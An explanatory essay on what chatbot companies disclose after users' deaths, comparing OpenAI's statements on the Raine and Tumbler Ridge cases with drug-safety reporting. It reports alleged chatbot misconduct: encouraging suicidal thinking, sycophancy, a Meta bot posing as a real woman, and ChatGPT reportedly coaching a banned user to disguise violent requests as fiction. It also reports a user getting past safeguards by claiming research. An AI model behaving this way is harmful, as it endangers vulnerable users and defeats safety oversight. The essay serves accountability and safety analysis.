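# What an AI developer should disclose publicly after a user's death

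## What a public account is and what outsiders could learn from it

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. That August, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), calls the case the first wrongful death suit against the company. The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI sent reporters a one-sentence statement of sympathy. The same day, the Los Angeles Times reported in *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’*, the company published a blog post admitting that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations.

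An engineer at another chatbot company who read the news that week would have wanted to know whether the same thing could happen in their own product. A psychiatrist with teenage patients or a regulator in another country would have had similar questions. What would OpenAI have had to publish to answer them?

### Four things a company may produce

After a user's death, a company may write for several different kinds of readers. It gives reporters a press statement with a sentence or two of condolence that commits the company to very little.

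A public account is everything the developer says publicly about a death linked to its product. Sometimes this is only a statement to the press. A fuller account might add a blog post, a technical report or a court filing that anyone can read.

A confidential report goes to an authority such as a regulator, whose staff can ask questions and compare the case with others. The company can include names, dates and whole conversations because the public will not read the report.

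A company can disclose a great deal in legal proceedings without the public learning much. Evidence given to a court or a coroner (the official who investigates certain deaths in England and Wales) helps to settle a question about one case, such as who is liable or how somebody died. In a US lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant evidence in a stage called discovery, and a judge may seal some of what reaches the court so that the public cannot see it. In January 2026, according to Edelson, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to the plaintiffs in a copyright dispute. The order did not give safety researchers access.

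### "Linked to", "contributed to" and "caused"

A death is linked to a chatbot when the person had used it and something, such as the timing or content of the conversations, gives a reason to look further. That standard is easy to meet. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when the Raines sued, according to the Los Angeles Times. At a suicide rate of one in 10,000 a year, close to the world average, about 70,000 people in any group of that size would die by suicide each year, even if none of them used a chatbot. Some of the ChatGPT users who died would have used it that week for something unrelated, such as planning a meal.

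To say that the chatbot contributed to a death is a stronger claim. It means that the chatbot's replies, alongside other factors such as illness or isolation, made the death more likely or made it happen sooner. To say that the chatbot caused the death is stronger still, because it means that the person would not have died when they did without those replies.

The Raines' side has made both stronger and weaker claims about ChatGPT's role in Adam's death. The complaint, as quoted in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025), calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", which is close to saying that those choices caused it. In a later summary, Edelson made the milder allegation that ChatGPT's instructions and encouragement "contributed to his death".

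The choice of verb matters less to outsiders who want to prevent the next death than it does to a jury. The company's records may show whether a safeguard failed to activate when it should have. Nobody may ever know what Adam Raine would have done if he had received different replies, but the company can say so frankly and still report whether the safeguard worked.

### The parts of a chatbot service

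To report a failure usefully, a company has to name the part that failed, and "ChatGPT" is the name of a whole service.

The model, the trained program that writes the replies, is the central part of the service. A service may use several models over time. The Raines' complaint concerns GPT-4o, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time they sued. Arshad reports that the company described GPT-5 as less prone to sycophancy, which means flattering users and agreeing with them.

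Before the user's first message, the company also gives the model written instructions that the user does not normally see. They might tell the model to offer a crisis line whenever a user mentions suicide. Staff can rewrite them without retraining the model, so the same model may behave differently from one week to the next.

Memory carries details from earlier conversations into later ones. Plaintiffs' lawyers count it among ChatGPT's defects. In the request that led to *Order Re* (2026), the San Francisco Superior Court ruling that grouped a dozen suits against OpenAI, they allege that "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details" helped make users dependent on the chatbot. Memory also makes testing harder, because a researcher with a new account has no history with the chatbot and may never see the behaviour that a long-standing user saw.

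Safety filters are separate programs that scan messages for signs of danger. They can block a reply, show the user a helpline or alert a member of staff. A filter can detect danger correctly and still have no effect if the company has not connected it to any action. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged many of Adam's messages (the counts are in dispute) but let the conversation continue. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege the company already used its blocking technology on requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

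People also review what the filters catch. Families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 allege that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged the shooter's account eight months earlier. They say a safety team urged the company to tell the police, but its leaders refused and only deactivated the account. Edelson notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police. If the families are right, the failure was a management decision, and no improvement to the model would have fixed it.

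The last item is the conversation log, which stores the user's messages, the chatbot's replies, the time each was sent and any safety flags. Investigators need the log to see what happened. They also need the model version, meaning the exact model, instructions and safety filters running at the time, to know which product to examine.

### A test for public accounts

Outside learning is what people outside the company can do with an account. Five questions measure it. After reading the account, can an outsider:

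1. recognise the same failure in another product;
2. test for it;
3. judge how common it is;
4. check that the company made the fix and that the fix works;
5. see what is still unknown?

A clear description of a failure is enough for outsiders to recognize it. To test for it, they also need to know the chatbot version, the length of the conversation, the kind of messages sent, and what the chatbot should have done instead. To judge how common it is, they need the number of affected conversations and the number the company searched. To check a fix, they need results from before and after it and a way to repeat the test. The account should also state what the company doesn't know, because readers tend to assume that anything left unmentioned is not a problem.

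Here is an invented statement from an imaginary company, about the death of an imaginary user.

> We are heartbroken by this loss, and our thoughts are with the family. The safety of our users is our highest priority. We have strong safeguards, we have recently made them stronger, and we will keep working with leading experts to improve them.

Every word of it may be sincere, and it fails all five questions. No reader could tell which safeguard the company strengthened, or whether that safeguard had anything to do with the death. The same company might have written this instead:

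> A user of our chatbot died by suicide in March. The family has agreed to this statement. The user was talking to version 4.2. When someone expresses suicidal intent, our safety filter should replace the chatbot's reply with a crisis message. It did so early in the conversation and then stopped. The user's later messages were vaguer, and the filter read only the latest 20, so it could no longer use the earlier ones. We wrote 200 test conversations that follow this pattern, each more than 100 messages long. Version 4.2 failed 62 of them. Version 4.3, which we released on 9 May, reads the whole conversation and failed 3. Outside researchers can apply to us for the test conversations and for access to both versions. We searched 2 million long conversations from March and found the same pattern in about 400. The search covered only English, and it cannot find cases in which the filter never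 reacted. We do not know whether the chatbot's replies affected the user's decision.

This account passes because a rival whose own filter checks only recent messages would know at once where to look, and could write similar test conversations the same day. The failure turned up in roughly one long conversation in 5,000, and given the company's caveats, readers should treat that as a minimum. The fix cut the failure rate in the tests from 31% to 1.5%. Because the company gave the raw numbers, a reader can work out that with only 200 tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. Researchers need access to the old version as much as the new one, because they cannot be sure that the tests detect the fault unless they can watch version 4.2 fail.

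The figure of 400 is the weakest part, because nobody without the company's logs can repeat the search. Outsiders can judge the search method, but they have to trust the count.

The second statement does all this without quoting the dead person's conversations or conceding that the chatbot caused the death. The company does plainly admit that a safeguard failed, and a lawyer defending it might well want that sentence removed.

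### Three older systems for comparison

Other fields have had to explain deaths in public for much longer. Drug regulators collect structured case reports of suspected harm, which people can file without proof that the drug was responsible, and search them for signs of a new danger. Like AI developers, they have to act while the cause is uncertain. Makers of medical devices issue field safety notices to tell users which devices are affected, what is wrong and what to do. A chatbot company would need to explain much the same things about a faulty version. In England and Wales, a coroner examines a single death, often one with several possible causes, independently of any company involved. The coroner can issue a prevention of future deaths report, and the recipient must reply in writing, normally within 56 days.

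The comparison between chatbots and drugs is weak in places. Two patients who take the same tablet get the same substance, but two people who type the same sentence into a chatbot may get different replies, depending on the chatbot's instructions, its memory, what each person wrote earlier, and chance. One user's log is therefore a poor guide to what the next user will see. Chatbots also change often. OpenAI released a new model in the less than five months between Adam Raine's death and his parents' lawsuit. Investigators can usually still find a tablet months after it was sold, but they may need the company to restore an old version of a chatbot.

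### How many lawsuits there are

Without company figures, outsiders who want to know how common these deaths are have little to count except lawsuits. The number of suits has grown quickly. In November 2025, *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) listed 13 product liability suits against AI companies. Eight were against OpenAI, and five were against Google and Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to fictional characters. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that by 4 September 2026 OpenAI alone faced more than 50 suits over psychological harm, injury or death. On 15 October, *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) put the total at around 80, a count that also included suits by state attorneys general.

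The blog calls its count unofficial, and the count is rough. Its list of states suing OpenAI includes Pennsylvania, but the linked complaint appears from its file name to concern Character.AI. Texas has also sued OpenAI since then, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

A narrower figure covers only the suits that California's courts are handling together. The February 2026 order grouped 12, including the Raines'. Matthew Raine had opposed coordination, and OpenAI had supported it. The group had grown to 33 by 1 December, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a report on The San Francisco Focal, a small local news site. OpenAI argues in that litigation that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would put it outside product liability law.

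None of these totals is a count of users who died. Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting filed thirty of the suits in the September figure. The eight states that sued on 14 October mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Many of the suits by users and their families also concern users who are alive. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven people whose cases lawyers filed together on 6 November 2025 had died by suicide.

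The totals also miss deaths. A family can sue only if it learns about the conversations and finds a lawyer. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon in April 2026, told The San Francisco Focal that the family went three months without information while the security forces examined the boy's devices. The pending count also excludes settled cases. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* reports that Character.AI and Google have settled a Florida mother's suit over the death of her 14-year-old son, as well as similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas.

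## What AI companies have said after deaths

### Chai, Character.AI, Meta and Google

Chatbot companies had been answering questions about deaths for more than two years before the Raines sued. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man who had spent six weeks talking to a character called Eliza on Chai, a chatbot app. Within days, Chai's founders told the technology site Vice that the app would now show a message offering help whenever a conversation turned to suicide. One founder said it would be wrong to blame the outside group that built the underlying language model, because Chai had tuned the model to be more emotional and engaging. That disclosure gave other developers a reason to examine their own tuning. Anyone with the app could also test the new feature, and when Vice's reporters did, the chatbot still gave dangerous answers with little prompting.

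Character.AI said less about its own role. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Character.AI posted its condolences without naming him and linked to a list of new safety features, including a pop-up with a crisis line and a reminder after an hour of use. It did not say whether any of them would have helped him. A year later, the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters from 25 November 2025, citing news reports and questions from regulators. It did not disclose whether anything in its own records had also influenced the decision.

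In August 2025, Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive impairment. He had fallen while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman and invited him to New York. Meta declined to comment on his death, but it confirmed that internal chatbot rules obtained by Reuters were genuine and removed passages that allowed romantic conversations with children.

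In March 2026, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who had died by suicide after long conversations with Google's chatbot, Gemini, sued the company. Google told reporters that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis line many times. It also said that AI models are not perfect, which is true but gives no information about the case.

### OpenAI after Adam Raine's death

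OpenAI has published more than any of these other companies. Its first post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), went up on 26 August 2025, 137 days after Adam Raine's death and on the day his parents sued. OpenAI did not name him. It referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" and said it had meant to write after its next major update.

Much of the post describes what ChatGPT is supposed to do, but OpenAI also described two ways it fails. First, OpenAI wrote that in a long conversation "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. Second, the safety filters, which OpenAI calls classifiers, sometimes rate a message as less serious than it is. OpenAI said it was adjusting the filters' thresholds.

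OpenAI's passage on safeguards weakening in long conversations is probably the most useful thing any AI company has published after a death. A rival could have started testing its own chatbot for the same problem immediately, whether or not OpenAI's explanation was correct. But OpenAI didn't say how long a conversation has to be before the safeguards weaken, or how often they do, so the rival would have had to guess both.

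The post's one measurement is that GPT-5 reduced "non-ideal" replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. OpenAI did not give GPT-4o's rate, which makes the figure hard to interpret. A 25% cut could mean a fall from 20 bad replies per 100 emergencies to 15, or from 4 to 3. OpenAI also did not say whether the test conversations were long, the kind in which it had just said the problems occurred. It published fuller test results that October, in a general post about sensitive conversations that was not a response to any one death.

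OpenAI also disclosed in August that its reviewers could report users to the police for threatening other people, but that it was not reporting users at risk of harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy. Earlier that month, Laura Reiley had argued in The New York Times that ChatGPT should have alerted someone who could step in before her 29-year-old daughter's suicide. Her daughter had confided in the chatbot for months. Gizmodo mentions her essay in *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*.

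OpenAI also gave the explanation about long conversations to reporters who asked about Adam. CBS News quoted it alongside the company's condolences in *OpenAI says changes will be made to ChatGPT*. OpenAI did not say in either statement that this had happened to Adam. Unlike OpenAI, his family's lawyers named a specific model that outsiders could examine. Gizmodo reported that they said they had tested several chatbots and found the problem worse in GPT-4o, and worse still in the paid version, which Adam had used.

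A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a plan for the remaining 120 days of the year. The company said it would soon send some conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models, which take longer to answer and, it said, follow safety rules more consistently. It also said that within a month parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's, switch off memory and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress.

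These promises were specific enough for outsiders to check whether the controls arrived, but not to tell how much the controls would have helped. An alert reaches a parent only if the family has linked the accounts and the system detects the distress, and OpenAI had just admitted that its classifiers could misjudge severity. The company also said the work had "already been underway", so readers could not tell which changes, if any, came from reviewing a death. OpenAI said it had consulted more than 250 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, but it did not say how many conversations its safeguards had failed in.

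OpenAI first named Adam on its own site on 25 November 2025, in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). It offered the family sympathy and said that, as a defendant, it had to answer their allegations. It argued that the complaint quoted "selective portions" of Adam's chats and warned that its reply included "difficult facts" about his mental health and circumstances. It had given the court the full transcripts under seal.

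OpenAI's reply, filed the same day, was blunter. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes a passage in which OpenAI said he had also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life.

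A hundred referrals don't show whether the safeguard worked. In August, OpenAI itself had described conversations in which ChatGPT first gives a hotline and later breaks its rules, and such conversations could also produce a hundred referrals. Telling the two cases apart would require knowing how many replies were harmful and when they came. The family's best-known number has a similar weakness. Their complaint, as CBS News reported, says ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, but a referral to a suicide hotline could itself count as a mention, so some replies may appear in both totals.

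On 17 December OpenAI added a note to the November post. The company said that the Raines had chosen to keep only a small part of the transcripts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on the rest.

OpenAI published its next post, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), on 27 February. A California court had just grouped the mental health suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court that more were coming. OpenAI asked the public to "reserve judgment" while the facts emerged in court, and conceded that court processes can be opaque. It repeated its November principles almost word for word. It reported "encouraging engagement" with parental controls but gave no figures. It also said it had new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and that it would share more about them in the coming weeks. In late April it again promised to share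 more about its work on long conversations in the coming weeks.

OpenAI also made slow public progress on its plan for a trusted contact, someone ChatGPT could notify about a user in trouble. In August 2025 it said it was "exploring" versions of the idea. In February 2026 it said the feature would arrive "soon", and it repeated the same sentence in April.

Later cases have involved failures that these posts do not cover. Luca Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire in England, got past ChatGPT's safeguards by saying that his questions were for research, according to the OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports on his inquest. Getting past safeguards this way does not require a long conversation. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died of a seizure. Her family's suit, filed on 27 October 2026, alleges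 that ChatGPT coached her to lower the dose of her epilepsy medicine, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*. Wan sent the chatbot an average of more than 1,500 messages a week, in Chinese. OpenAI's remarks about long exchanges may be relevant to her case, but its posts are about users in distress, and she was asking for medical advice. If a company responds to every death with the same account of its crisis safeguards, it will not address cases like hers.

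### OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old ChatGPT user, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge on 10 February 2026. OpenAI's account of what it had known came out in stages, usually after someone else had spoken first.

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 20 February that OpenAI staff had debated months earlier whether to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed part of the report that afternoon. According to the statement quoted in Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025, had considered referring it to the police, and had contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* quotes the company's test for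 a referral as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called OpenAI representatives to Ottawa. After meeting them on 24 February, he told reporters that "of course a failure" had occurred, Taylor (2026) writes in *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*. He complained that OpenAI had brought no "concrete changes", and the justice minister threatened a new law, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

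Two days after the meeting, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent Solomon a letter, which the company published online. She wrote that an automated system had detected the account, and that human reviewers had then considered banning it and referring it to the police. They banned it but did not refer it, because they did not see "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before staff could refer the case. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, the company would refer the same account.

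O'Leary also disclosed that a different OpenAI system, which tries to detect banned users who open new accounts, had missed Van Rootselaar's second account. The company found it only after Van Rootselaar's name became public, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary promised better detection of repeat offenders, regular reviews of the automated thresholds and a direct contact for Canadian police.

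Another company could use this letter to check whether its own rule for calling the police requires a more complete plan than most people would type out, and whether a banned user can sign up again. But O'Leary did not mention any disagreement among the staff. Edelson, relying on the Journal, says roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. The plaintiffs now say two reviewers recommended contacting the police, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026).

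O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the loosening came before the shooting. If staff had reviewed old bans under the looser criteria, they might have referred this account in time. O'Leary did not say in the letter whether they had done such a review. Solomon soon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that OpenAI would not comment on the request, though Solomon said Altman had told him a reassessment had already begun. Publishing the result, even as a single number, would have told the public how many similar cases OpenAI had not referred under the old rule.

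Altman apologized on 24 April in a letter that Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) prints in full. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the banned account. He said he had agreed with the town's mayor and David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, that a public apology was necessary. He did not mention the second account or anything ChatGPT had written to the shooter.

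Four days later OpenAI set out its procedures for threats of violence in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), without naming Tumbler Ridge. The policy in this post differs from the one in its August 2025 post, but OpenAI did not point out the change. In August, OpenAI wrote that if reviewers found an imminent threat to others, it "may refer it to law enforcement". In April it wrote "we notify law enforcement" and included the looser criteria from O'Leary's letter.

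The public learned what was in the second account from the magazine Mother Jones. Mark Follman reported there in September that Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT about the ban, and that the chatbot had explained why the system flagged her and advised her to present violent requests as fiction or hypotheticals. In an interview for *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Follman said OpenAI had declined to answer his questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account. If Follman is right, the chatbot helped a banned user get around its safeguards. O'Leary's letter describes the referral in detail but doesn't mention the chatbot's replies to Van Rootselaar.

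By then the lawsuits had multiplied and OpenAI was saying much less. When survivors filed 30 more suits in September, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote on social media that the company would "continue to engage in good faith". The Canadian Press reported in *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) that Eby accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation. McIntyre reports that in November OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 suits. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots.

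### The statements side by side

The table covers eight of OpenAI's written statements. The first five concern suicide, and days are counted from Adam Raine's death and from his parents' suit. The last three concern Tumbler Ridge or the policies at issue there, and days are counted from the shooting. A "change" means a specific change, made or planned.

| Statement | Days since death | Days since suit | Case named | Model version | Conversation described | Failure | Cause | Change | Measured result | Follow-up promised |
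|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post, 26 Aug 2025 | 137 | 0 | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Post, 2 Sept 2025 | 144 | 7 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Post, 25 Nov 2025 | 228 | 91 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Update, 17 Dec 2025 | 250 | 113 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Post, 27 Feb 2026 | 322 | 185 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
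| O'Leary's letter, 26 Feb 2026 | 16 | No suit yet | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Altman's apology, 24 Apr 2026 | 73 | Suits began in spring | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Post, 28 Apr 2026 | 77 | Suits began in spring | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

In all eight, OpenAI neither identified the model version involved nor described the conversation. The only measured result it gave, the 25% in the first post, is a general comparison of two models.

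In the five statements about suicide, OpenAI never named a case and a failure together. It wrote about Adam Raine separately from the failures and changes. Someone who reads all five will learn that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations and that Adam died after using ChatGPT, but not whether weakened safeguards had anything to do with his death. Character.AI's first post similarly listed new features without naming a failure they were meant to fix.

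O'Leary's letter is the exception because, within 16 days, she named the case, described what went wrong and said what would change. The next day, OpenAI published its February post on the suicide lawsuits, in which it asked everyone to wait for the courts.

### Why OpenAI said more about Tumbler Ridge

O'Leary's letter contains more about internal decisions than all five statements about suicides combined. The Raine case also raises questions about internal decisions. According to Gizmodo, Jay Edelson, the Raine family's lead lawyer, has said he expects to show a jury that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release of GPT-4o. OpenAI did not discuss that release decision in any of the five statements.

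Pressure accounts for part of the difference. OpenAI confirmed the debate over a referral on the day a newspaper revealed it, and wrote its most detailed letter two days after ministers had complained to the company directly. O'Leary said outright that ministers had requested the police contact. But heavy coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the Raine suit also received it. The Journal had a particular fact from inside the company, which OpenAI could confirm or deny but could hardly ignore. Meta had been in much the same position when Reuters obtained its chatbot rules.

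The cases differed in other ways. Nobody had yet sued over Tumbler Ridge when O'Leary wrote, whereas OpenAI's posts about suicide began on the day of a lawsuit. She was also explaining a staff decision about when to call the police. That is easier to admit than a fault in the model, because hundreds of millions of people use the model and other plaintiffs could cite the fault. Two cases at one company can't show how much each difference mattered. But litigation probably mattered a good deal, because OpenAI said less about Tumbler Ridge once the suits arrived, even though the press and the provincial government kept up the same pressure.

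### Reasons for saying little, and the families' replies

OpenAI has given several reasons for its restraint. In the November post, it said these cases involve private information that needs care in a public court. In the February post, it added that facts take time to collect and that a first complaint often leaves out much of what happened. Both points are fair, since a parent may not want details of a child's suffering on a company website, and a company that explains a death within the first week may well get it wrong.

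Privacy is a good reason to withhold a transcript but a poor reason to withhold the model's name or test results, which reveal nothing about the person who died. The argument also depends on whose privacy is at stake, and the Raines themselves wanted most of Adam's transcripts unsealed.

OpenAI also asked the court to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's logs secret, citing the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. On 3 December 2026 the judge noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy and ordered most of the logs released, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI went to court in British Columbia to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge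 shooting* (2026).

Families and their lawyers have objected to the companies' conduct as well as their secrecy. When PolitiFact asked OpenAI about the Raine case, the company referred it to the statement about "selective portions" of Adam's chats. J. Eli Wade-Scott, one of the family's lawyers, told PolitiFact that ChatGPT had "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said". Readers could not yet see the full record that both sides were describing. Mathias Habib's family sued in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, put a parent's response at the top of its announcement, saying that the company is free to hold conversations with children and that, as a result, "I can no longer talk to mine."

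The day OpenAI announced its commitments, Meetali Jain, another of the Raines' lawyers, told CBS News that they were promising but that an independent body should hold AI companies to them.

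## Reporting a death before its cause is known: drug safety

In February 2026, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment to give the facts time to come out in court. A drug company, by contrast, usually has 15 days to tell the regulator when a patient dies and a doctor or relative suspects its medicine. It isn't expected to know by then whether the medicine was responsible.

Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale, relies on reports of suspected harms because trials are too small to detect rare ones. A trial with 3,000 patients has only about a 14% chance of including a case of a reaction that affects one patient in 20,000. Once the drug is on sale, cases turn up one at a time in different hospitals and countries. If every doctor waited for proof before reporting a case, nobody would have enough cases to establish whether the drug was the cause.

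### Four facts and a deadline

A case report is valid once the company has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an event. An age or a set of initials is enough to make a person "identifiable" without a name, because it suggests that a real person exists. It also helps staff notice when two reports describe the same death. The reporter does not have to argue that the drug caused the event. If a doctor or relative contacts the company unprompted, regulators treat that as a sign that they suspect the drug.

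These standards come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published the current text as *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), and it took effect in the European Union on 18 March 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also adopted it, and says in *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* that the update clarifies how companies should handle newer sources of reports, such as social media.

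In the US, a company has 15 calendar days to report an event that is both serious and unexpected. Every death counts as serious, and "unexpected" means that the drug's labelling does not list the event. The EU allows 15 days for all serious suspected reactions and 90 days for non-serious ones. Each period starts when the company has the four facts. The company must then follow up, for instance by asking for medical records or autopsy results, and send what it learns as an update to the same report.

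The complaint the Raines filed on 26 August 2025 contained all four facts. If ChatGPT had been a drug, OpenAI would have had to report Adam's death to a regulator by 10 September at the latest, and could have said in the report that it doubted the link.

Companies send these reports in an electronic format called E2B, now in its third revision. It has sections for the reporter, the patient's medical history, the event and its outcome, test results, and every drug the patient was taking, with doses, dates and batch numbers. It also has a free-text narrative. The reporter and the company give their opinions about the cause in separate fields, so a family and a manufacturer can disagree in the same document without delaying it.

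### What the public can see

In 2026, the FDA replaced its public databases with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The system launched on 11 March and did not change companies' reporting duties, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). The FDA said at the launch that it had been processing about 6 million reports a year across seven databases. It now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly.

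Anyone can search the new dashboard for a drug and see what people have reported about it. The FDA withholds information that would identify a patient. The drug dashboard that AEMS replaced also left out the narrative, and people who wanted one had to request a redacted copy under freedom of information law. The public pages of the EU's database, EudraVigilance, leave out the narrative too. They give only the patient's age group, and they show whether a case came from inside or outside the European Economic Area but not which country.

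If a public row lists only a drug, an event, and the patient's sex and age group, the reader still knows a good deal, because the drug and the event are the most informative parts. With a chatbot, anything harmful would be in the replies, so an engineer at another company would learn almost nothing about what to look for from a row that gave only "chatbot, suicide, male, 12 to 17".

The FDA warns readers on its dashboard's web page that reports may be incomplete or duplicated, that nobody has verified them, and that filing one is not an admission that the drug caused the event. A chatbot company could put the same warnings at the top of a public account of a death.

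### Judging a single case

After a report arrives, assessors may grade how likely it is that the drug caused the reported event. Many use a scale from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs the World Health Organization's database of case reports. The table simplifies the scale's four main categories.

| Category | Timing | Other explanations | After the patient stops the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
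| Certain | Plausible | None fits | The event clears up, and returns on restarting if a test is needed |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely | The event clears up as expected |
| Possible | Reasonable | Illness or another drug could also explain it | Unclear or unknown |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Illness or another drug is a plausible cause | Not decisive |

Two further categories cover cases that assessors cannot grade. A case is "conditional" if more data may settle the question, and "unassessable" if the information is insufficient or contradictory and nobody can add to or correct it.

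A drug's role in a suicide is rarely rated higher than "possible", because the patient cannot stop the drug and recover, and there are nearly always other explanations. A "possible" rating is still enough for a report. On the public record, ChatGPT's role in Adam Raine's death would probably get the same rating, because his parents describe months of harmful replies and OpenAI describes suicidal thoughts that began years earlier.

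Some deaths linked to chatbots would be easier to grade. Bowen Wan's family alleges that ChatGPT coached her to cut her epilepsy medicine before she died of a seizure. Doctors know that cutting such medicine can cause seizures. Her chat log could show whether ChatGPT gave that advice, and pharmacy records or blood tests might show whether she followed it. An assessor would still have to consider whether she could have had the seizure on her full dose.

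### Looking for a pattern across reports

Regulators learn more from many reports together than from any one of them, and they search the reports for signals. The glossary in the EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024* (2024) defines a signal as information that suggests a new, possibly causal link between a medicine and a harm and warrants investigation. The FDA publishes a list of such signals, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, while it is still evaluating them. Listing a drug does not mean the FDA has concluded that the drug caused the harm.

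The proportional reporting ratio (PRR), the simplest statistical tool for finding signals, compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular event with the same share for all other drugs.

| | Suicidal thoughts | Any other event | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| All other drugs | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

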